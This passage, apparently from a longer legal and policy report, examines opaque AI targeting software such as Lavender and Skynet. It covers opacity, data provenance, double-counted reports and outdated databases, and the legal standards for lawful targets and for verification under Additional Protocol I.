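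The distinction between opacity in practice and opacity in principle hardly matters to an officer with three minutes, but it matters a good deal to whoever buys the software. Training, specialists and time can reduce opacity in practice. If the model is opaque in principle, the buyer can choose a simpler one, hope for better research, or accept test results instead of reasons. A simpler model can be a realistic choice because it often performs about as well on records that consist of counts and categories. Public accounts of Lavender do not establish how complex its model is. Human Rights Watch believes it uses positive-unlabelled learning, but that method concerns the examples a program learns from and is compatible with either a short list of weights or a huge network.

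When a model is complex, the officer cannot see the reasons for its output and gets no warning when it is used on cases it cannot handle. Arthur Holland Michel, in the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, points out that even subtle differences in how data are collected can make a high-performing model fail. He cites a US Air Force targeting program that seemed to be right 90% of the time but was right about 25% of the time. The problem is less serious when the user can check the output against other evidence. Wood and Rebera imagine software that flags an unarmed person as a threat. The person on duty cannot tell why, but sees no weapon on the video and does not act on the alert. An officer given a score built from years of phone and address records has no such video to check.

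An untrained user who reads a score of 87 as an 87% probability would make the same mistake even if they could inspect every weight used to calculate it. Opacity that comes from a lack of training is the easiest kind to fix, since an army can train its officers or add a statistician to the staff, much as it already employs people who understand blast effects. But Holland Michel warns that training has had little effect on some deep-rooted biases, and that a screen showing every uncertainty may overload its users and make their decisions worse.

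### Answers that somebody withholds

Secrecy means that somebody knows the answer and has chosen not to share it. An intelligence service may hide an informant's name because the enemy would kill him, or hide its ability to intercept a network because the enemy would stop using that network. A supplier may hide its code and test results so that competitors cannot copy them. The officer then cannot judge how reliable the source is, or tell whether somebody is withholding a good reason or has none.

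An armed force can often solve this problem for the officer without publishing anything. NATO forces have long graded reports with a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the content, so a reader can judge how far to trust a report without knowing who supplied it. A defence ministry can also require in its contracts that suppliers show their documentation to its own testers and lawyers. Both remedies are harder to arrange late, because an ally may refuse to share the intelligence behind a target it has proposed, and a ministry that has already bought a system has less bargaining power.

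### Records that have lost their history

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from, when somebody collected it and what others have done to it since. Suppose an informant whom analysts consider fairly reliable reported two years ago that, according to a cousin, a man was storing rifles. A merged profile may reduce all of that to the entry "weapons: yes". This can happen without anyone concealing anything, because records from different sources have to fit the same columns before software can combine them, and those columns have no place for the fact that the claim was second-hand.

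The officer can no longer ask whether the informant is still trustworthy or the rifles are still there. Even a perfect explanation of the model would not help, because it would trace the score back only as far as the entry "weapons: yes". Engineers can keep the source, date and grade attached to each item with little effort if they plan for it before merging the data. Restoring these details afterwards may be impossible, because the link from the profile to the original report is gone.

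Information can be hidden from the person who decides even without machine learning. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA director George Tenet explained the mistake to Congress that July in the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency. The CIA had a street address but needed coordinates, and none of the three maps consulted showed the headquarters. An intelligence officer therefore estimated its position using a land-navigation technique that the military teaches for locating distant objects and that gives only approximate results. The estimate fell on the embassy, about 300 metres from the headquarters.

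Nobody explained or questioned the method at any of the three CIA meetings held to review the proposed target. Tenet told Congress that the estimate "took on the mantle of fact". The file contained no caution about the location, so reviewers at US European Command and on the Joint Staff assumed it was accurate. They compared the coordinates on the target sheet with what an analyst at the government's mapping agency had entered in a database, a check that Tenet called circular.

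The reviewers could have understood the navigation technique in a few minutes, but they did not know that anyone had used it. One officer, who heard of the proposal by chance, remembered seeing information that the headquarters was a block away. He telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike, but his doubts never reached anyone senior enough to stop it. Tenet was speaking for the agency at fault, and China's government has never accepted that the bombing was an accident. His account of the reviews is still believable because it reflects so badly on the CIA.

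### How one report becomes three

The circular check made one estimate look like two. Software that merges records can make the same mistake across a whole population. An invented example shows how much this matters.

Before any reports arrive, the probability that a certain man is a fighter is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. Three reports then link him to an armed group. Each is ten times as likely to appear if he is a fighter as if he is a civilian. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, each independent report multiplies the odds by ten. Three independent reports therefore raise the odds to 1,000 to 49, a probability of about 95%.

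Now suppose that all three reports repeat one intercepted call. An analyst summarised the call, a second agency quoted the summary, and an ally passed the quotation back. The second and third reports would follow from the first whether or not the man is a fighter, so they add no evidence. The odds that he is a fighter are then only 10 to 49, a probability of about 17%. The screen may look the same in both cases, with three reports from three organisations and a high score.

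Reports are "independent" in the narrow sense used here if, when the man is a civilian, one false report does not make another more likely. Reports about a real fighter should agree, and that agreement is no cause for suspicion.

Even a modest risk of repetition can make three reports much weaker evidence. Suppose each kind of report turns up for 50% of fighters and 5% of civilians, which keeps the ratio at ten, and that for one person in ten, fighter or civilian, all three reports would come from a single source. Among 1,000 fighters and 49,000 civilians, about 160 fighters and 250 civilians will then have three reports against them. The chance that a man with three reports is a fighter falls from 95% to about 39%. For about 245 of the 250 civilians, the system counted a single false report three times, since three separate mistakes about the same civilian are very rare. An officer who knows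 that repetition happens only 10% of the time might well think it safe to ignore.

Holland Michel writes that fusing sources, each with its own inaccuracies, can increase the total uncertainty of the output. Fusion can also reduce uncertainty, which is why armed forces merge data. This benefit depends on knowing which sources are independent, and people can establish that only if each report still carries a reference to its origin. The reference can be a code, which keeps a source secret while still showing when several reports come from it.

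### Old entries and empty ones

Merging also puts records of very different ages side by side. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior American defence official explained that analysts designate buildings as possible targets years in advance, and that an entry may then go unreviewed until planners consider a strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites *Los Angeles Times* reporting that some American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at the site of the school in Minab but flagged them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed the mistake on the people who compile such target lists.

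Showing the date of every entry would be a simple improvement, but it would help only if people acted on the dates. CNN reported, in a story carried by the American television station KEYT, that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources attributed this to "expediency".

A missing record can mislead as badly as an outdated one. Before the Belgrade strike, staff searched several databases for embassies, hospitals and schools near the coordinates and found none. The Chinese embassy had moved there in 1996, and American officials had visited the new building, but the databases still placed the embassy about four miles away. Tenet explained that the databases existed to catalogue targets, so diplomatic buildings got little attention.

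An empty search result is weaker evidence when the records are less complete, but the officer sees the same blank space on the map either way. Suppose one city block in ten contains a school. If a database lists 95% of schools, a search that finds none reduces the chance of a school on the block from 10% to about half of one per cent. If it lists only 30% of them, the chance is still about 7%.

Sometimes the information exists but is missing from the system in use. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Holland Michel reports that operators had failed to load a list of protected sites into the aircraft's guidance system, which contributed to the misidentification of the hospital as a Taliban compound. In other cases nobody has recorded the facts. The legal researcher Yéelen Marie Geairon, in *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), gives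 the examples of improvised repairs to power and water networks and informal routes for delivering aid. If a model has no entry for an improvised water pipe, it will forecast no harm from cutting the pipe. More computing power cannot fix that, so someone has to collect the missing facts, or at least mark the map "not surveyed" where it now shows nothing.

### Proxies and inherited labels

Some entries are accurate, recent and well sourced, but still mislead because they are only proxies, like the phone calls in the case against Christo. A shared address can mislead in the same way, because two men registered in one building could be members of the same cell, brothers, or a landlord and his lodger.

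Skynet, the American program that scored phone users in Pakistan, gave a well-known journalist a high probability of belonging to al-Qaeda because of his phone use and movements. Holland Michel notes that his score was higher than those of many actual members. Reporters who cover an armed group go where its members go and talk to the same people, so more data of the same kind would probably have raised his score further.

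An officer who sees only "network association: high" cannot think of the innocent explanation that "six calls to a known member, who is the suspect's brother" would suggest. Showing the underlying fact beside the inference would help, unless the model uses so many proxies that nobody could read them all.

Proxies can also recreate the problem of the repeated call even when every source is separate. Suppose three signs each raise the odds that a man is a fighter tenfold. He shares an address with a fighter, he phones him often, and their phones move around together. These facts come from a housing register, a phone company and a location database. A fighter's civilian brother may show all three signs because he is the man's brother. Software that multiplies the odds by ten for each sign will count the family relationship three times. A model trained on enough examples of fighters' relatives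 could learn to discount the combination, but only if somebody had correctly labelled those relatives as civilians.

When a profile describes a man's contact as a "known militant", an investigator may have confirmed it, or an earlier run of the software may have flagged the contact and somebody shortened "suspected" to "known". In the second case, if developers train the next version on that record, they are training it on the software's own guess. Holland Michel warns that feeding the results of biased predictions into further predictions amplifies the bias. Errors can also spread without retraining. A wrongly flagged shopkeeper can raise the scores of dozens of customers who phone him, and any who cross the threshold will raise the scores of other people. If the army later records everyone it killed from the list as a fighter, the list will appear accurate.

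Recording "suspected by software" separately from "confirmed by other evidence" would interrupt the loop, and so would excluding unconfirmed labels from training. Both measures have to come early, because by the time the officer sees the score, the old guess may be several steps back, in the file of someone the officer has never heard of.

### Who can see what

The missing knowledge is spread among people who rarely share what they know. A supplier may understand the model but know nothing about the potential target, while the operator knows a little about the target but almost nothing about how the model works. Armed forces seldom publish what each person sees on screen, so the table generalises from public accounts and ordinary staff practice, and particular forces will differ.

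| Person | Can typically see | Typically cannot see | Could often obtain by asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Name or object, score or label, location, some of the underlying records, perhaps live video | How the model weighs the records, whether reports share a source, where labels came from | The original reports, if an analyst is available and there is time |
| Commander | A summary of the target, a map, weapon options, an estimate of civilian harm | Individual records, and any doubts or dates that staff left out of the summary | Most of what the force itself holds, though not always an ally's sources |
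| Legal adviser | The target file, the stated grounds for attack, the result of the search for protected sites | Error rates at the current threshold, the quality of the training labels, how complete the list of protected sites is | Test reports and further intelligence, subject to clearance and the supplier's contract |
| Supplier | The code, the model's design, results on the test data it received | Live intelligence, the facts of a particular attack, whether the person killed was a fighter | Little, unless the armed force reports mistakes back to it |

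## Whether a person can judge on grounds they cannot see

None of these people sees the whole case against the man with the score of 87, yet one of them has to approve the attack. Several organisations and writers hold that such an approval is not a judgement at all. Their argument has four steps:

1. A person has to determine whether an attack is lawful.
2. To determine this, the person must weigh the facts that bear on it, such as what the man does for an armed group.
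3. An opaque output gives the person a conclusion without those facts.
4. A person who acts on the output alone therefore approves the attack without judging it.

The closest published version of this argument is in Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva. Human Rights Watch argues that when operators cannot tell how unreliable an inference is, they judge the lawfulness of an attack from a picture of events that they cannot test. The ICRC reaches much the same conclusion, using the image of a human rubber stamp. An Israeli officer reportedly used the same image to describe working with Lavender.

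In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, written for the British disarmament group Article 36, Guyot and Moyes (2026) worry about legal frameworks built around "moments of morally engaged human decision-making". Branka Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, is as concerned with pace as with opacity. She argues that if recommendations arrive faster than people can question them, judgement becomes "procedural rather than genuinely reflective". An article in Responsible Statecraft claims that armed forces now delegate the most critical choices about who dies to systems that nobody in charge can explain. Public accounts of Maven, in which people select targets on a map, do not support such a broad claim.

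Writers often combine this argument with one about human dignity, but a person can hold one without the other. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) distinguishes the claim that nobody should reduce persons to objects of calculation from the claim that decisions about fundamental rights must come from accountable human deliberation. Someone who objects to calculation would reject the score of 87 even if the officer could read every record behind it, so opacity matters in its own right only to someone whose concern is deliberation.

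### Seeing the reasons, or knowing how far to trust the result

The argument depends most on the claim that judging means weighing the relevant facts. This claim has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the officer must see which records the output was based on and how much each one counted. In the weak form, the officer must know how far to trust the output in this kind of case and be able to check it against something else.

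Human Rights Watch uses both the strong and the weak form. It objects that operators cannot understand how a system generated an output and so cannot interrogate it, which fits the strong form. Its other objection, that operators cannot see when an inference is unreliable, fits the weak form. A good set of test results would partly answer that objection, even if operators still could not see how the model worked.

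The strong form rules out too much. Few naval officers could explain how their radar turns an echo into a dot on the screen. A soldier who stops at a sniffer dog's signal does not know what the dog smelled, and jurors rely on DNA matches although none of them could repeat the laboratory work. It would be strange to say that none of these people exercises judgement. Seeing the reasons does not guarantee judgement either. An analyst could read the records of all six of Christo's calls and still approve the rating without considering who else phones soldiers.

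A defender of the strong form can fairly answer that radar measures something physical, whereas calling a man a member of an armed group also involves a legal classification. If developers count civil defence workers as militants when they train a model, an officer who accepts its label unknowingly accepts their view of the law too. But the officer could avoid that mistake by learning what the label means and whom the developers counted as militants, without seeing how the model weighs its thousands of features. The weak form should therefore also require the officer to know what the model's output means.

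This amendment changes the rest of the argument, because the output of a well-tested system is itself evidence in the case. If software is right nine times out of ten about people like this man, an officer who sees that it has flagged him has learned something about him. If nobody has tested the software, the officer cannot tell how much the flag is worth. The argument now supports a narrower conclusion, that a person approves without judging if they act on an output without knowing how far to trust it and without checking it. This still applies to an officer who only checks a man's voice for 20 seconds.

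A check is useful only if it can change the decision. In the invented territory described earlier, the software listed 18,000 fighters and 19,600 civilians, so 48% of the people on the list were fighters. Suppose analysts look for a further sign, in a source the software did not use, and find it for 80% of the listed fighters and 8% of the listed civilians. That gives 14,400 fighters and 1,568 civilians with the sign, so about 90% of the listed people with it are fighters, compared with 17% of those without it. The officer still cannot see how the software produced the score, but now has good grounds for treating the two groups differently.

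### Informants and analysts

Commanders have always acted on sources they could not inspect. For example, a commander may act on an informant's report of rifles in a house without meeting the informant or knowing what the informant was thinking. People also have motives that software lacks, such as money and revenge. Reboot's *Ghost in a Rhetorical Machine* quotes one of +972 Magazine's Israeli sources, who had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

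The usual reply is that a commander's staff can question people and hold them to account. They can ask an informant who reports rifles whether he saw them or only heard about them, and when and where. His answers are new evidence, and if he is lying he may contradict himself. Developers can also add a language model that answers questions about a score, but its explanation may not match the process that produced the score, so someone would have to check the explanation too.

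Accountability is a less decisive difference between an analyst and software. Weirich (2024), a philosopher, objects that Lavender "lends the illusion of authority to an entity that can't bear moral responsibility". An analyst who invents evidence may lose their career, and fear of this encourages care. But many accountable people are still wrong, and an armed force can still punish the officers who bought the software or set its threshold.

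Commanders sometimes act on a report from an ally's unnamed source, whom they can neither question nor punish. If that is lawful, being unable to question a source cannot by itself make it unlawful to rely on that source. Armed forces grade such reports and look for confirmation, which applies the weak form of the requirement to human sources.

A better reason to treat human sources differently is that when an analyst recommends a target, at least one person has normally looked at facts about that target and drawn a conclusion. Article 57 binds planners too, so a commander can reasonably leave part of the assessment to staff. With an opaque score, nobody may have considered whether this particular man is a fighter. The developers looked at training examples, the officer who set the threshold looked at totals, and the officer who approves the attack sees the score. If an analyst has examined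 the man's case independently, as the IDF says its rules require, the commander has much less need to understand the model.

A careless analyst's mistakes affect only the files that analyst handles, and a colleague may notice them, whereas a faulty model repeats its mistake in every file with the same pattern. This regularity makes the mistake easier to find and correct, provided that somebody tests for it.

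### Whether a proven error rate is enough

Someone who cares mainly about results might say that reasons don't matter. If tests show that software mistakes fewer civilians for combatants than analysts do, an officer who follows it protects more people than one who insists on understanding every case. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully knowing how they work, although they can see whether the patient wakes up.

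The weak form of the argument allows this reply, but proof is hard to get in war. Bo (2025) disputes the common claim that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people, and considers the comparison behind it flawed. Claims about decision-support software call for similar caution. To show that software outperforms analysts, someone would have to test both on the same cases and know the right answers.

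Showing that an error rate is low also takes many cases. If investigators check 300 randomly chosen cases and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If an armed force could reliably establish who had died in only one of every 20 strikes, it would need 6,000 strikes to collect 300 results. The sample would probably not be random either, because forces are more likely to investigate strikes that attract complaints.

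By that time the error rate may have changed. The ICRC warns that training data can quickly lose their value once a conflict begins, because each side keeps changing its behaviour to surprise the other. Human Rights Watch points out that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another, and that simulations and operational tests give only a partial picture of how a system can fail.

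An armed force can investigate a random sample of the people on its list before attacking any of them, to learn how accurate the list is. It can repeat the check whenever the threshold or the enemy's habits change. Israeli staff reportedly did something like this once for Lavender. The main difficulty is establishing whether the people in the sample belong to the armed group. If analysts could easily identify a group's junior members, the force would have little need for the software.

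A low error rate can support the officer's decision only after somebody has measured it. Chapa, writing about proportionality, distinguishes assessments based on the evidence a person had, which matter for judging the person, from assessments based on the facts, which matter for judging how harms and benefits fell. The reasonable commander standard is based on the evidence the commander had. An officer who trusts an untested system that happens to be excellent has been lucky, and a successful strike does not make the approval a sound judgement.

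Even a well-measured error rate does not account for the number of attacks. The Conversation's *Gaza war* observes that a 10% error rate would be devastating across 37,000 life-and-death decisions. It would mean 3,700 mistakes if the army attacked everyone on the list. Suppose analysts working by hand listed 500 targets and were wrong about 20% of them, or 100 people. The software's error rate would be half theirs, but it would wrongly list 37 times as many people.

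### Trained judgement in place of explanation

Wood and Rebera also reject the idea that a commander must see inside a system, but they rely more on the commander's character and experience than on test results. They define practical judgement as a trained ability to recognise what matters in a situation without working through a rule, which is close to what Aristotle called practical wisdom. Their example is an enemy soldier who is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. Software may correctly classify him as a lawful target, but only a person can question whether anyone should shoot him.

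They argue that people can apply the same ability to the software. An operator can get to know an opaque system much as a handler gets to know an animal, by learning the signs that it is near the limit of what it does well. They think technical explanations may help build this familiarity but cannot replace it.

Wood and Rebera's default is not to use an opaque system. A commander should first try a deterministic system, which follows fixed rules, or give the task to subordinates. The opaque system becomes an option if the commander would otherwise run out of the judgement needed for later decisions. Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a finite resource that fatigue, stress and overload deplete and rest restores, so a nap is sometimes the right operational decision. A veteran may use little judgement on a decision that would exhaust a novice.

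They imagine a commander who watches an enemy mobilise. She can handle the present threats but expects that a second front, or sabotage in her rear areas, would overwhelm her. She might then let opaque software sort her surveillance data or launch interceptors at incoming missiles. Choosing what to delegate also uses up judgement, so she has to be honest about her limits. If her remaining capacity for judgement were measured on a scale from 100 to 0, she should end the day close to 0. If she has much left, she delegated too early. Superiors should take the choice away from commanders who cannot assess their own limits.

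Under Wood and Rebera's default rule, wanting more targets is not a reason to delegate, though it is reportedly why the Israeli army turned to Lavender. Human Rights Watch makes the related legal point that a force cannot excuse skipping precautions with time pressure that it created by choosing a fast method of attack.

The comparison with an animal handler is less convincing for scores, because a handler soon finds out whether the dog was right. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, jointly concluded that it should be trusted only where the environment is regular enough and people can learn from it. An officer who approves hundreds of names and seldom finds out who died has little chance to learn, and may grow more confident in the system without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

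The meter also causes trouble because a commander who plans to finish at 0 has nothing in reserve for a surprise attack, or for noticing that the software has gone wrong. She would also rely most on opaque software when she was least fit to supervise it. Fatigue harms decisions, but it is less clear that people draw on a single store of judgement. When 23 laboratories retested a related theory about self-control in 2016, they found an effect close to zero.

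Wood and Rebera say that a commander should not deploy a system without a minimal understanding of how it works and what mistakes it might make. They present judgement as one layer of protection alongside technical and institutional ones. This position is close to the weak form of the argument. They disagree with people who think a full explanation is necessary or sufficient.

### Killing on the strength of a resemblance

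A force that has measured its error rate properly and found it low still has to decide whether that is enough to justify killing one particular man. Philosophers of law have debated a similar question about courts for decades.

Jonathan Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. There are no tickets and no witnesses. The organisers sue one spectator for the admission money. The probability that he did not pay is 0.501, and civil courts normally decide for whichever side is more probably right. Yet Cohen thought "our intuitions of justice revolt" against ruling for the organisers on this evidence. They could use the same evidence to win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

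A higher probability does not obviously remove the discomfort. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, described two men who independently shoot at a third. Tice fires 95 pellets, Simonson fires five, and a single pellet kills the victim. The pellet has a 95% probability of being Tice's, but Thomson expected readers to feel uneasy about convicting him of murder on that basis.

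Thomson suspected that such cases lack evidence with a suitable causal connection to the alleged fact. If a witness says the taxi in an accident looked red, a red taxi would explain what the witness saw. The fact that six in ten taxis in town are red has no such connection with the accident. The witness may be less reliable than the statistic, so the advantage of the testimony cannot simply be that it makes a red taxi more probable. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise Thomson's answer as a sort of guarantee that the verdict will not be right merely by luck.

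Thomson accepted some statistics as evidence. An employer's wish to discriminate could explain both its workforce's racial make-up and why it refused a particular applicant, so figures about the workforce can be evidence about that refusal. Some of the records behind a score have a similar connection. If Christo belongs to the opposing army, that would help explain why he phones its members. Living in a district where many men are fighters is more like sitting in the rodeo. A score can combine both kinds of evidence, and an officer who cannot see how they were combined cannot tell whether 87 reflects mainly what the man did or mainly where he lives.

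The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* collects replies from people who think that legal proof is a matter of probability. One reply is that thin evidence is itself suspicious, because a court would expect to see more. This is a weak reply in the rodeo case, where no more evidence can exist, but a stronger one in war, where staff can often watch a house for longer or ask another source. An officer who has only a high score should want to know why there is no other evidence. Another reply is that everyone belongs to many groups with different rates. Christo is one of the people who phone soldiers, but he may also be a soldier's brother, and the choice of group can change the answer considerably.

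Some probabilists set the required probability by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes would be. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version for criminal trials, the odds of guilt must exceed the harm of convicting an innocent person divided by the harm of acquitting a guilty one. If a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. One could apply the formula to an attack by comparing the harm of killing a civilian with that of leaving a fighter alive. But unlike a court, which must convict or acquit, an armed force can often wait and gather more evidence. If another day of surveillance has few drawbacks and might clear the man, attacking now can be the wrong choice even if there is a 95% probability that he is a fighter.

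*Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021) objects that the rodeo example is unlike real litigation, which starts from a specific act rather than picking a defendant and then looking for something he might have done. Software that scores a population starts from the people. This leaves a person with fewer ways to be cleared, because an alibi does not change how closely he resembles someone else.

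War, however, already permits killing people because they belong to the enemy's armed forces. *Article 51 Self-Defence Against Individuals* describes traditional war as a depersonalised confrontation between collectives. Enemy forces may lawfully kill a conscript who has never fired a shot, even while he is asleep in barracks. One could therefore argue that requiring evidence about the individual makes sense for courts, which punish people for what they did, but not for armies.

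That argument is mistaken because evidence of membership is not the same as membership. The conscript belongs to the army and wears its uniform because he belongs to it, so the uniform has the causal connection that Thomson was looking for. A man whose phone habits resemble those of militants may not have joined any armed group. He may not know about the resemblance, and he cannot take it off like a uniform. The resemblance can contribute to a reasonable belief that he is a member, and the law allows for reasonable mistakes, but resemblance alone does not make him a lawful target.

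A force also cannot treat the people it lists by mistake as ordinary incidental harm. Suppose it attacks a lorry carrying 19 fighters and one civilian prisoner. It is aiming at the fighters, and must weigh the prisoner's expected death against the military advantage under the proportionality rule. Now suppose it has listed 20 men who sleep in separate houses, and only 19 are fighters. It aims at each man, including the one listed by mistake. There may be no fighter in his house, and so no military advantage to weigh against his death. The force has to justify each strike by the care it took to verify that particular man's status.

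### Four degrees of dependence

How much the officer must know about an output depends on its role in the decision. The table applies the weak form of the argument to planned attacks on people.

| Role of the output | What happens | Does the argument defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| A lead to investigate | Staff open an inquiry and decide on what they find | No |
| One checked input among several | Staff compare the output with independent evidence that already makes a strong case | No |
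| The deciding input | Other evidence leaves the man's status open, and the output settles it | Yes, unless the force knows how much the output adds in such cases |
| The only input | The officer has no other evidence that the man is a fighter | Yes |

A lead is safe to use only if the investigation that follows could clear the suspect. Suppose investigators look for ten suspicious signs, each of which appears by chance in 5% of civilians. If the signs are independent, about 40% of civilians will show at least one. Investigators who stop at the first sign they find will therefore treat many false leads as confirmed. They also need to look for facts that would count against the suspicion, such as a job that explains a suspicious pattern of phone calls.

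When the output is a deciding input, the officer needs to know how strong it is as evidence. Suppose the other evidence leaves a 50% chance that a man is a fighter. If a high score is nine times as likely for fighters as for civilians, it raises the chance to 90%. If it is only twice as likely, the chance rises to 67%. If the score and the other evidence both come from the same phone records, the score may add nothing. An officer who cannot tell which of these cases applies is guessing, although a force with recent and relevant tests could provide that information.

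Relying on a single output can be reasonable. A ship's crew may fire at an incoming missile because of what the radar shows, since engineers have tested whether the radar identifies such missiles correctly and the crew has only seconds to act. Staff who plan an attack on a named man at home usually have time to check other evidence, and the duty to verify requires them to make whatever checks are feasible.

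The published proposals differ on how far users may rely on an output. The ICRC recommends that an output never be the "sole basis" for a legal assessment and that users cross-check it against all other reasonably available intelligence. Guyot and Moyes want rules that stop AI-driven systems from serving as the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions, which would also rule out letting an output settle an otherwise open case. The weak form of the argument supports their stricter rule whenever the force lacks good test results, which will be most of the time in war.

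A tool that an army introduces to suggest leads may become the deciding input once staff stop expecting to disagree with it, even if no one changes the rules. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* warns that a machine's apparent authority can "subtly displace human interrogation of the output".

Outsiders can seldom tell whether an output supplied a lead or determined the decision to attack. Marijan describes the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed in an American strike in Iraq in 2024. A joint investigation by *The Independent* and Airwars identified him as the first publicly known victim of an airstrike in which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. That acknowledgement does not establish which role the software had. To find out, an investigator would need to know what other evidence the officers had and whether they would have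 attacked without the output.

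## Deciding who or what may be attacked

To work out what software contributed to an attack, an investigator must first know what the officers needed to establish. A person is a lawful target if he belongs to the enemy's armed forces, if he belongs to an armed group and has a fighting function in it, or while he takes a direct part in hostilities. An object is a lawful target if it passes a two-part test in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I. Each test depends on a different fact, and the records that armed forces collect are much better evidence of some of these facts than of others.

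### Soldiers, members of armed groups and civilians who fight

Soldiers in a state's regular forces are the easiest case. Domestic law determines who belongs, and members normally wear a uniform. The ICRC's 2009 guidance, *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, treats them as non-civilians whatever their job, so an army clerk may be attacked just as a sniper may. Medics and chaplains are exempt, as is anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. An attacker with a captured personnel list can therefore establish nearly everything the law requires about a soldier, provided the list is current. A soldier who leaves active duty and returns to civilian life regains protection from attack, but his name may stay on the list for years.

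Armed groups have no such legal register. Their members often live among civilians, may wear no uniform, and may do work that has no equivalent in a state's army, according to the Reiss Center on Law and Security at New York University. The ICRC therefore looks for a "continuous combat function", which a person has if his lasting role in the group is to prepare, carry out or command acts of fighting. A group's political and humanitarian wings remain civilian. The ICRC adds that membership of the fighting force cannot depend on "abstract affiliation, family ties, or other criteria prone to error".

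Phone records are mostly evidence of affiliation. Six calls show that two phones were in contact and suggest that their owners know each other, but a man can be in contact with a fighter without having a fighting function himself. An intercepted order addressed to him comes much closer to meeting the legal test, as does a payroll that names his combat unit. Even a model that predicted affiliation perfectly would not establish whether he had a fighting function.

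The United States defines membership more broadly than the ICRC does. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts the ICRC's guidance with the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, under which belonging to a hostile armed group can be enough to make someone a target. A man who cooks full-time for the group may then be attacked, as an army cook may be, whereas the ICRC would class him as a civilian. Defenders of the American view find it unfair to protect one cook and not the other. Critics reply that armed groups, unlike armies, do not enrol their cooks, so a broad definition can easily include relatives and shopkeepers.

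The US manual also lets commanders infer membership from circumstances, such as using a safe house closed to outsiders or travelling along the group's secret routes. Location data can show both, so the same profile may be stronger evidence of membership under the US test than under the ICRC's. Developers have to choose between the two tests when they label training examples, and an officer cannot tell from a score which one they chose.

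Civilians who belong to no armed group lose protection from attack only while they are carrying out particular acts. Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* sets out two of the three conditions in the ICRC's guidance. The act must be likely to damage the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to harm protected people or objects, and it must cause that harm directly, in one step. The third condition, explained in the ICRC's online casebook, is that the act must be specifically designed to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of another. Preparing for the act and travelling to and from it count as part of it.

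A profile compiled over months is poor evidence that a civilian may be attacked, because it describes his habits and the rule concerns what he is doing now. A man who drove ammunition to the front on Monday was a target then, but he is not one on Thursday while he mends his roof, unless he does such work so regularly that he has in effect joined an armed group.

In its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court classed members of Palestinian armed groups as civilians, but held that someone who has made such a group his "home" and commits a chain of attacks can also be targeted between those attacks. The army must still show that the particular person took part in such a chain.

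### Buildings, bridges and other objects

Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

Satellite images are good evidence of an object's nature and location. An image can show that a vehicle is a tank, and a map shows whether a bridge is on the only road to the front. Use is harder to establish, because an office block with a command post inside looks the same from above as any other, and the command post can move out overnight. "Purpose" means what the enemy intends to do with the object later, which data can rarely do more than suggest.

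The advantage from attacking an object depends partly on the attacker's own plans, which no record about the object contains. Blowing up a bridge may achieve nothing once the retreating enemy has crossed it. A "military objective" label in a database therefore applies only to the day on which somebody entered it. The entry for the school in Minab seems to have stayed the same after the facts behind it changed.

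The Protocol has no "dual-use" category, although commanders often use the term for power stations, ports and railways. A power station is a military objective if it passes both parts of the test, and otherwise it is a civilian object. If it is a military objective, the harm to the civilians who depend on it becomes a question of proportionality.

### The duty to verify and the rule on doubt

Article 57 obliges those who plan or decide upon an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful. If they have checked and still doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires them to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as schools, houses and places of worship.

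Taken literally, the rule on doubt would prohibit most attacks. Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, writes in *2023 DOD Manual Revision* (2023), part of a series on the West Point law blog Articles of War, that doubt "almost always exists" in targeting. States and courts have therefore qualified the rule in considerably different ways.

| Origin | Standard |
|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | In case of doubt, the person counts as a civilian. The text sets no degree of doubt. |
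| United Kingdom | The rule applies only to "substantial doubt". |
| Norwegian military manual | Commanders weigh the doubt against the consequences of not attacking. |
| Yugoslavia tribunal, *Galić* | Nobody may attack a person if it is not reasonable to believe that he is a combatant. |
| US rules card for troops in Iraq | "Reasonable certainty" |
| US counterterrorism strikes | "Near certainty", a requirement of policy and stricter than the law |

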